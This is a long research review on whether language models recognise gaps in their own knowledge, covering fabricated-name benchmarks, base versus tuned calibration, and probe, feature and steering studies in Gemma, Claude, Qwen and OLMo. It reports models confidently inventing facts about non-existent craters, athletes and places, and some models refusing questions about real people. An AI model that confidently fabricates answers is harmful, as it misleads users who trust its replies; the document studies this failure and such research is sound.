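Recent models still make up answers about fabricated names. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in *PhantomBench*, invented a meaning for 42 per cent of 1,060 made-up technical terms and 31 per cent of the made-up events, places and works. The older Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, at 37 and 19 per cent. Larger models don't always do better either. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model gave a location for 43 per cent of the made-up events, places and works, while the 14-billion-parameter model did so for only 16 per cent.

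Small models that run on a phone or laptop can be much more willing to answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested one on 110 questions with false premises, including questions about things that don't exist. It made up answers to 69 per cent of them, while comparable Gemma and Llama models did so for 26 and 13 per cent respectively. It refused only 0.7 per cent of 150 answerable questions. The researchers call this a failure to recognise when a question should not be answered.

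The researchers' own figures suggest otherwise. The model answered 99.3 per cent of the sound questions and 69.1 per cent of the faulty ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a strongly negative criterion of about −1.5. It seems to have distinguished the two kinds fairly well and answered most of the faulty ones anyway. The estimate depends on a single refusal among the 150 sound questions, but d′ would still be about 1.6 if the true refusal rate for those questions were 2 per cent, the top of the researchers' margin of error. The estimate can't show whether the model detected that something was missing or just that the question was odd.

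Developers also publish results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has a section on false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly all measures of honesty, which include resistance to false premises. The later cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have no separate section on false premises, but do report tests of factual recall.

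One of these tests is AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics and doesn't let the model look anything up. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports an average score of 0.57. This is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and the two shares can't total more than 1, so the model answered at least 57 per cent of the questions correctly and at most 21.5 per cent wrongly. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The two models' overall scores were too close to tell apart.

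Knowing more facts and knowing when to abstain don't always improve together. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. If that is right, a confident answer from a recent model is weak evidence that the model had no sign of its own uncertainty.

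### With and without web search

These scores don't directly measure how often a chat application will mislead someone about a made-up crater, because many applications search the web before they answer. *PhantomBench* reports that searching often helped Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude to abstain, probably because the search found nothing, but it doesn't measure the effect. This clearly benefits the user, but the abstention is then based on the lack of search results, from which a person who knew nothing about craters could draw the same conclusion.

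Searching has its own problems. A rare but real term may return few useful results, particularly in languages other than English. Some hospitals and government agencies can't let a model search at all, for privacy or security reasons. A search may also reveal the test, since anyone who looks up "Marathon crater" could find the Hacker News thread that explains the trick.

A false assumption is also harder to catch when it comes at the end of a longer search. *HopRefusalBench* uses questions that an assistant has to answer in several steps. The early steps are sound and lead to a real entity, but the last step depends on a false assumption about it. By then the assistant has found plenty of relevant pages, so it can't rely on an empty search to reveal the problem. It has to notice that none of those pages supports the last step.

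A test of the model's own knowledge should therefore turn search off in the settings. Starting the question with "Without looking it up", as Thatjoeoverthr suggests, is less reliable because the application may not follow the instruction. When search is on and the model can choose whether to use it, its choices can show that it treats names differently before it has seen any results. For example, it might look up the Marathon crater and Maple Creek but answer from memory about Chicxulub. An application that searches for every name doesn't provide this evidence.

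## The same model before and after instruction tuning

Some developers publish a base model alongside the assistant they built from it. Both had the same pretraining, so if they treat the Marathon crater differently, instruction tuning caused the difference. If the base model can already distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, tuning didn't create that ability. Only the self-knowledge reading predicts that the ability changes whenever the replies change.

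### The speaker that a prompt implies

A base model is hard to question because its answer depends on the kind of document the prompt seems to belong to and who seems to be writing. Given "Tell me about the Marathon crater", the model would state a diameter if it were continuing an encyclopedia entry, but in a forum thread it might write as someone who had never heard of the place. Neither answer would be a report on the model's own memory.

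When asked who will be president of Russia in 2080, the base version of Llama 3 has answered "Sergei Ivanov", while the tuned version answered that it didn't know. The base model can give the same reply as the tuned one if the prompt presents the text as the output of a system that doesn't make things up, so the difference doesn't by itself show that tuning taught the model where its knowledge stops. With that prompt, the base model answers "I don't know" for 2080 and still gives a president's name for 2018, although on some attempts it gives a made-up name for 2080.

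The base model already had the knowledge it needed to decline. When prompted for the date its training ended, it gave a date in June 2022, so it could tell that 2080 was far in the future. A truthful speaker would decline to name the president in 2080, but texts that mention one are mostly fiction or forecasts, which do give a name. The new introduction changed which speaker the model was predicting without changing what it knew. Still, nobody can know who will be president in 2080, so declining is weak evidence that the model can detect gaps in its own memory.

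Researchers can also set up the speaker with examples. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, gave the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B several complete sentences about the areas of lakes, then an unfinished one to complete. Other question types included some questions with no answer, such as where a living person died, and about a third of the examples for those types ended in "none". For each person, they collected 128 completions and accepted a city only if at least 40 per cent named it. Across all question types, their system withheld an answer in 89 per cent of cases where none existed, and 72 per cent of its abstentions were right. Part of the abstaining happened outside the model, though, because the researchers' program counted the completions.

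Examples in the prompt can also affect the result. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how models and people describe abstract concepts, reports that more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable when the prompt contained one example. Two more examples helped, but when the researchers chose examples that emphasised one kind of content, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points and the tuned models' answers by 3 to 4. A researcher who adds examples of "I don't know" may therefore change a base model's response criterion while measuring it.

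Reading token probabilities avoids the need for a reply. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses unfinished text such as "Is Norminsk real or fictional? It is", with other names in place of Norminsk, and calculates

p = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)],

where P is the probability the model gives to each word as the next one. Before any further training, the average p for real things exceeded the average for invented things of the same types by 0.938, where 1 would be perfect. The format doesn't require a model to behave like an assistant, so it would suit a base model too.

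### What a base model can tell about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran the first large study of this kind, at Anthropic. They worked almost entirely with base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Their first measure, P(True), has three steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States.
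2. A new prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The researchers read off the probability the model gives to (A).

This needed no extra training. The models' right answers tended to get a higher P(True) than their wrong ones, and on most tasks the larger models judged their answers better. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50 per cent and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved the calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the models could already tell them apart and needed the examples mostly to use the scale properly.

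P(True) applies to an answer the model has already given. The crater question requires a judgement before the model answers, which Kadavath and colleagues measured separately as P(IK), the probability that "I know". The base models did need extra training for this. The researchers first tried to get the models to state a percentage in words, but adding examples brought no major gains, so they gave the model an additional output and trained the whole model with it. They asked each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they labelled the question as known 20 times and as unknown 10 times in the training data.

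On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. Without training on other tasks, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing short programs and 0.61 on completing story passages. It also changed with information in the prompt. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18 per cent to 78 per cent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Assistant training can't explain these results, because nobody had tuned the models to be assistants. But researchers had trained them to produce P(IK), so the results don't show that a model without that training would say "I don't know" at the right times.

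Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether P(IK) measured only how hard a question was. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and selected the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46 per cent on the questions only it got right and 41 per cent on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 48 per cent on the questions only it got right and 41 per cent on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore depended partly on the model, but the differences were small, and it probably measures general difficulty to a large extent.

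Another result complicates the claim that instruction tuning causes models to answer when they should abstain. When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply. Even the largest base model was biased against choosing that option, and adding examples to the prompt didn't remove the bias. So at least some of the bias against rejecting every option exists before tuning.

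### Confidence before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the comparison well known. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probabilities the base model assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. After tuning, the match was much worse. The two versions scored about the same on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them, so a loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

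Poorer calibration doesn't have to mean poorer discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues found that a tuned version of their own model looked badly miscalibrated, but that one adjustment largely corrected it on three different tests. They raised the temperature, T, to 2.5, which makes a model's probabilities less extreme. With two options, the adjusted probability p′ follows from the original p:

p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/T).

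At T = 2.5, a probability of 99 per cent becomes 86 per cent and 90 per cent becomes 71 per cent. The probabilities stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Tuning had exaggerated the model's confidence, and adjusting the single number T corrected most of this.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to answers in the model's own words. They asked each question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but tuning by reward systematically damaged this calibration, as did asking a base model to reason in writing first.

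Their explanation also answers the Hacker News poster's argument that a model has little to learn from about where its own knowledge stops. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70 per cent on many questions, but that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Lowering that probability would improve the model's predictions of its training text, and pretraining favours any such improvement that is easy to learn. To make the adjustment from the first word, however, the model needs to estimate how likely it is to give that answer before it has written any of it. It could therefore learn something about its own knowledge from its prediction errors, even if nobody wrote about that knowledge. Nakkiran and colleagues proved one step of this argument and supported the rest with weaker proofs and experiments.

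In 2026, Cacioli compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on trivia. The tuned version answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and the base version 48 per cent. But the probabilities they assigned to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.83 for the tuned version and 0.85 for the base. On a second set of questions, the tuned version did slightly better on a related measure. The trained-response reading predicts this result if the two versions' ordinary replies differ, though the comparison covers only one pair of small models.

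The effect of tuning on confidence also depends on what developers reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained two copies of an assistant, OLMo 2 7B, one with rewards for correct answers and the other with rewards that also took its confidence into account. On questions that require combining several facts, both copies were right about 61 per cent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.38 for the first copy and 0.09 for the second. Discrimination improved much less, with an AUROC of 0.51 for the first and 0.58 for the second.

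### Refusals before and after tuning

Tuning appears to matter more in studies that count expressions of uncertainty. Yin and colleagues tested 20 models on their mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, and tuned models usually scored higher than the base models they came from. Vicuna, a tuned model with 13 billion parameters, beat a 65-billion-parameter base model from the same family. But adding instructions and examples to the prompt raised the score of davinci, a base version of GPT-3, by about 28 per cent, and the gap between it and its tuned successors became small. Some of the tuned models' advantage may therefore have come from recognising what kind of reply the question called for.

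The F1 score can't separate sensitivity from response criterion. It combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A model that never expressed uncertainty would score 0, while one that always did would score 2 × 1,032 / (2 × 1,032 + 2,337), or about 47 per cent, though neither would be distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

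*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used questions closer to the one about the crater. Its test, UnknownBench, includes 2,078 questions about invented animals, foods, medicines and other things, and 2,072 about real ones. It also has questions with false premises, and ordinary questions in which an invented word replaces a noun. The table shows how often four models refused over the whole test. The values of d′ and c are calculated from those rates, with any reply that isn't a refusal counted as a claim to know.

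| Model | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.02 | −1.46 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 10.1% | 25.5% | 0.62 | −0.97 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 6.2% | 7.7% | 0.11 | −1.48 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.5% | 53.8% | 1.03 | −0.42 |

The base models' refusals hardly distinguished questions that had answers from questions that didn't, with a d′ near zero. Tuning may have created the ability to tell them apart, as a defender of the self-knowledge reading would expect, but the base models may already have had information that their refusals didn't reveal. Liu and colleagues identified refusals by searching for words of abstention, apology or denial, and a base model is unlikely to write such words unless the prompt implies a speaker who would. Kadavath and colleagues' base models did have information about their own answers that only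 the right format brought out.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that a model's answers can diverge widely from the information in its internal states. Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Classifiers reading the models' internal states could separate the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers could not. Tuning made the answers worse, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average. On another task, judging whether statements containing "not" were true, several base models answered poorly even though their internal states reflected the truth, and tuning fixed their answers. Neither task concerns self-knowledge, but the results mean that a rise in d′ after tuning, like the one in UnknownBench, may come from better use of information the base model already had.

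The Allen Institute for AI releases copies of its OLMo models from each stage of training, which allows a more detailed comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a classifier used the internal states of OLMo 3 7B to judge whether statements were true. Its error fell from 0.29 early in pretraining to 0.11 in the finished base model, and further after tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the internal direction for truth largely carries over from base to tuned models, while the one for refusal doesn't.

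*Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared the replies of OLMo 3 7B across its tuning stages. After preference training, the model made more claims that the evidence supported, and refused more often, than it had after training on example answers alone. A higher threshold for answering would explain the extra refusals but not the extra supported claims. The model may have become better at choosing when to answer, or it may have written longer replies when it did answer.

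Some self-reports seem to appear only with tuning. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes adding the pattern for a concept to a model's internal states and asking whether the model notices anything. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B did no better than chance, and detection rose above chance only after preference training. In similar tests by Lindsey, base models often reported an added concept when there was none, and no base model succeeded overall. It is unclear how much of this failure comes from a missing ability and how much from the difficulty of getting a base model to answer as itself.

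### Can the assistant be ignorant of what the network knows?

Instruction tuning gives a model a regular character to write as, the assistant. If the tuned model still works by predicting what this character would say, the character could be ignorant of something the network has learned, and "I don't know" would be true only of the character. The model might also predict that a well-read assistant could describe any crater, and so write a description even when it had none to recall.

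*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note about one of Alibaba's models, tests the first possibility. The researchers trained the model on the claim that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024, on what a cutoff means, and on many true facts from 2025, such as Mark Carney's election win in Canada. They then introduced the model in different ways and asked it about those facts. If the model were predicting an ignorant character, it should decline to answer when introduced as Qwen but answer when introduced as Claude.

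| Introduction | Declined, citing the cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The model is Claude | 2% |
| The model is Qwen (short version) | 5% |
| The model is Qwen (long version) | 6% |
| Roleplay as Qwen | 17% |

The character had only a small effect, which was largest when the model was explicitly told to play a part. Whether the model had learned the facts mattered much more. Before the training, it declined 36 to 56 per cent of the questions, depending on the introduction. This suggests that its abstentions mostly depended on what it knew, as the self-knowledge reading requires.

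When the researchers taught the model one new fact, it also became more confident about facts they hadn't taught it, but no more accurate. This weakens the conclusion above, because some of the drop in refusals may be a general shift in the response criterion.

The researchers also trained the model on documents stating that Qwen believes something false. When this was a harmless error about biochemistry, the model usually repeated it more often as Qwen than as Claude. It did so less often when the error could harm a user. The researchers had expected stronger effects and considered the result negative overall. For this model at least, a character's supposed ignorance is probably a minor reason for saying "I don't know".

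### What counts as known can change too

Tuning can also affect recall. Khalil and Mourad asked models for the areas of 100 places and took the most frequent of 8 to 12 answers. The base version of Gemma 3 27B was right 88 per cent of the time and the tuned version 59 per cent. The tuned version still scored only 58 per cent when given the same unfinished sentences as the base version. The loss was only 8 points for both Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo, so the size of the loss depends on how developers tune a particular model. In Cacioli's trivia test, the tuned version of Llama 3 did better than the base version.

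Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 forgot facts. The base version gave the correct area at least once for 95 per cent of the places, and the tuned version did so for only 69 per cent. But tuning often makes a model's answers less varied, so a correct answer could be missing from a dozen attempts and still be retrievable in some other way. Khalil and Mourad also chose the best wording for each version using the same 100 places, which makes all the scores slightly too high.

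Whatever the cause, researchers have to test each version's recall separately. Suppose they used the 88 areas that the base version of Gemma 3 recalled as the list of known areas for both versions, and that the 59 the tuned version recalled were all among them. A tuned version that reported its own knowledge perfectly would answer "yes" to 59 questions and "no" to 41. But 29 of those correct "no" answers would count as misses against the base version's list, and its hit rate would be 67 per cent instead of 100. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can also learn the false answers they produce during tuning, so a model may give an answer more consistently even though it is still false.

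### What the comparison leaves undecided

The best evidence from base models concerns questions with real answers, not made-up names. To test names directly, researchers could give every released OLMo checkpoint matched real and made-up craters in the "real or fictional" format, and compare d′ there with d′ for the same checkpoint's ordinary replies. If d′ stayed level across training stages in the "real or fictional" format but rose in ordinary replies, tuning would have taught the model to use a distinction it could already make.

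Even that result would need careful interpretation. The web now contains many chatbot replies, including refusals, so a recent base model may learn during pretraining how an assistant declines to answer. Older base models, such as those Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022, were trained on less of this text.

A researcher can see that a base model gives its wrong answers lower token probabilities, but the model's "I don't know" may not depend on that difference. If it doesn't, the probabilities aren't evidence of registration.

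## What happens inside a model when it meets an unfamiliar name

Researchers who have a copy of a model can look inside it for a sign that a name is new to it. They can also change that sign without changing the question, which is the test needed to establish registration.

### Probes, features and steering

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token, and each layer adds an adjustment to those numbers. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token. The layers also use a process called attention to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the last token of "Marathon crater" can reflect the whole name. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

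A probe is a simple classifier that reads hidden states. To build one that detects fabricated craters, a researcher would take three steps:

1. Run the model on questions about many real and fabricated craters, and save the hidden state x at the last token of each name.
2. Find a list of weights w and a constant b that make the score w·x + b high for real craters and low for fabricated ones. (To get w·x, multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results.)
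3. Check whether the score also separates craters that the researcher left out when choosing the weights.

If it does, the hidden state contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of crater, though the model may not use that information.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few patterns, which it picks from a dictionary of many thousands:

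x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of the same length as the hidden state, and each a is the strength of that pattern in this state. Training favours keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers call the patterns features and name each one after the kind of text in which it is active, so a label such as "unknown name" is an interpretation.

Steering tests whether a pattern affects behaviour. While the model is running, the researcher adds the pattern to the hidden state with some strength α:

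x′ = x + αd.

If adding the "unknown name" feature while a model processes a question about Chicxulub makes it reply that it doesn't know the place, then the feature can influence the reply. Any large disturbance may disrupt a model's output, so researchers compare the result with the effect of adding random patterns.

### Features for names a model knows

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such features in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and prompted the Gemma models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

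The unknown names therefore belonged to real things, and the labels depended on what each model could recall. This tests self-knowledge more closely than comparing real names with invented ones would. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are rough, because a model may guess a fact about a name it doesn't know, or know facts other than the ones they asked for.

They then gave every feature a separation score:

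s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active).

A score of 1 would mean that the feature was active on every unknown name and no known one. To find a feature that worked for players, films, cities and songs, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four categories and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They found a feature for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers.

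In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". "Turquoise Submarine" is the most like the Marathon crater, because both words are common and only the combination is new.

To test whether the features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown things. The model refused some of them without steering, and almost all of them when the researchers added the unknown-name feature. Adding the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly. In one published example, though, it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to describe.

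These additions were about twice as large as the hidden state. They show what the feature can do under conditions that a user's question would hardly produce. A second experiment is better evidence about ordinary refusals. The researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write the unknown-name pattern, and refusals fell sharply. If refusals had depended only on the wording of the question, removing this pattern should have made little difference.

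The feature also affected recall. Some of the model's attention heads fetch facts about a name and carry them to the point where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous. The feature had much less influence on whether the model claimed to know something. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little.

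Ferrando and colleagues limit their claim to recall about named things and say it doesn't imply other forms of self-knowledge. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a replacement for parts of the model out of 30 million features, traced which features contributed to a reply, and tested the result by changing those features in the real model.

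They compared two questions: which sport Michael Jordan plays, and which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude answered "Basketball" to the first and apologised that it could find no record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin. The mechanism that they propose has five steps:

1. A chat between a person and an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
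3. If the model knows a lot about the person, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers.
5. If nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, the reply begins with an apology.

On this account, the model refuses by default and answers only if it recognizes the name, so it can decline a question about Batkin without having to detect that it lacks information. This resembles the modest kind of self-knowledge in which "I don't know" results from a failed search.

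The researchers' interventions mostly supported the account. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and only large interventions had interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from those.

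The mechanism may also explain why a model answers when it should abstain. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active, and Claude declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

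Claude knew who Karpathy was, and that seems to have lifted the refusal even though it couldn't recall a paper. The "known answer" label therefore overstates what the state tracks, at least in this case, because a state that reflected whether the particular fact was available should have stayed inactive. A question about Maple Creek could cause the same failure.

### Which part tuning supplied

The refusal mechanism may come from tuning. When Lindsey and colleagues left out the chat format and gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". The weights were the same, but no conversation with an assistant had activated the refusal. According to the researchers, tuning trains a model to avoid such guesses when it writes as the assistant.

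Models seem to learn to recognize names before chat tuning. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, yet the features they found changed refusals in the chat version. The researchers suggest that tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. Refusing doesn't generally help a base model predict text, but treating known and unknown names differently does, because a known name makes some continuations much more likely than others.

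Stronger evidence for this comes from Pythia, a family of base models whose training text is public. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) replaced the subjects of sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in" with invented names of a similar background. In a sample of names they checked against the training text, depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times and the median invented name between zero and two times. In every model with more than two billion parameters, a probe at the last token of the name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.9. The probe worked best on layers just before the middle of the network, roughly where Ferrando and colleagues found their features.

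The Pythia models completed the sentences with specific places whether or not the name had appeared in their training data. Srinivas and colleagues regard this as a failure to give a vaguer but true answer, such as "a region in his country". It is hardly a failure for a base model, which learned to predict text where sentences that begin "Allan Peiper was born in" usually continue with a specific place. A base model can have a signal that a name is unfamiliar without having been trained to answer more cautiously because of it.

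Not every tuned model refuses by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found features in Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, that signalled it was about to refuse. A search through 32,768 features found none that signalled it was about to invent an answer. The model seems to answer unless something stops it. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended, although it also got most of the obscure earlier questions wrong. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly.

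Kazei attributes the difference to tuning, and points out that Meta has described training Llama 3 to refuse where it would be confidently wrong, while Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes nothing similar. The two models also differ in pretraining, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Still, the best explanation for all these results is that the ability to recognize names comes mostly from pretraining, while tuning determines whether the assistant refuses by default and how recognition affects that default.

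### When a model has the signal and answers anyway

If tuning has to connect recognition to refusal, some models should show recognition without refusal. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts* tests this with questions in Polish about real and invented Polish people and cities. Bielik and PLLuM are models adapted to Polish. The table shows how well a probe did alongside the share of answers that were refusals.

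| Model | Probe's AUROC, real against fabricated | Refused, fabricated names | Refused, real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 62% | 44% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0% | 0% |

Probes could distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones in all four models, but only Gemma's replies reflected the difference, and the model with the clearest probe signal never refused. If the models could also use the difference that the probes read, the three models other than Gemma count against the strong form of the self-knowledge reading.

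Gemma's refusals, however, are evidence against the view that the behaviour is only a trained response. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* reports the effects of steering Gemma along an internal pattern for familiarity when it was asked about athletes. Making well-known athletes seem unfamiliar raised refusals from 24 to 100 per cent. Making obscure and invented athletes seem familiar cut refusals from 73 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Random patterns of the same size produced garbled text and no refusals. The test used only 42 athletes in each group, and the pattern came from the same athletes, so the effect may be smaller for others.

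Gemma's refusals depend on more than whether a name is familiar. It refused more than half of the questions about real people but only 3 per cent of those about real cities, which suggests that its developers made it especially cautious about biographies. A model that would refuse to describe an invented athlete might still describe an invented crater.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap in a small test of Gemma 2 2B, reported in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked the model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two sets perfectly (an AUROC of 1), but the model still made up an answer to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

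The researchers explain this by the angle between two patterns, one that detects invented names and one that produces refusals. The cosine of the angle between patterns u and v is

cos θ = u·v / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u. It is 1 if the patterns point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, so adding the detection pattern does little to produce a refusal. The cosine was almost exactly the same in the base model.

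The angle between the two patterns explains less than it seems to. The researchers built both patterns from lists of words that open a cautious or a confident reply, and both lists favour "I" over "The", so the small overlap may come partly from their choice of words. Llama 3.2 1B also had nearly perpendicular patterns, with a cosine of 0.20, but it refused every question about an invented thing. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the angle can't predict whether steering will work. Tuning did change where the names fell along the detection pattern. In the base model, real names scored as more uncertain than invented ones, and tuning reversed the order.

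A mixture of the two patterns worked better. On a harder set of questions, it raised refusals from 40 to 73 per cent for names that sounded invented and from 13 to 60 per cent for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It caused one new wrong answer or refusal among 55 questions about real things. So the model could refuse questions about invented things far more often while answering those about real things almost as well, though each group of questions was small.

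Ferrando and colleagues produced near-total refusal in this same model with a single feature, while Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature for unrecognised names up to fiftyfold and changed nothing. The results may differ because of where each team intervened. Ferrando and colleagues intervened in the middle layers, adding their features from the name onwards, early enough to affect which facts the later layers retrieved. Galeone and colleagues amplified their feature in layer 22 of 26, when the model had little processing left to do.

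Timing is also central to an explanation from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They examined ten tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that have no known answer or that lack the necessary information. Before the first word of each reply, they calculated a margin:

Δ = (score of the likeliest opening that answers) − (score of the likeliest opening that abstains).

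On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B scored the answering word 3.25 higher than the abstaining one. A model's scores are logarithms of relative probabilities, so this margin made the answering word about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely. On average, the margin favoured answering for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had some information about which were which.

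The researchers then identified the parts of each model that mattered most to the margin, typically about 5 per cent of the total. Parts that favoured answering tended to come in earlier layers, and parts that favoured abstaining came later and often failed to outweigh them. When the researchers amplified the later parts up to a thousandfold, the models answered unanswerable questions about as often as before, which suggests that weakness in those parts wasn't the whole problem. A small classifier that read the activity of all these parts decided correctly whether to answer or abstain 12 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' description of unwarranted answers as a failure of control, not of knowledge, although the classifier had learned from labelled examples and the models hadn't.

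Even the first word of a reply doesn't determine the rest. Kazei steered Qwen3 1.7B on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, and nearly all the replies then opened like a refusal, with phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30 per cent became refusals, and the others still gave an answer. Forcing the opening word without steering had about the same effect. This partly supports the Hacker News poster's idea of commitment bias, since changing the opening changed some replies, but not most. Steering away from refusal mostly turned refusals into false answers and left nearly all the correct answers unchanged, so the pattern seems to control whether the model attempts an answer rather than what it can recall.

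### Whether a probe reads the model or the question

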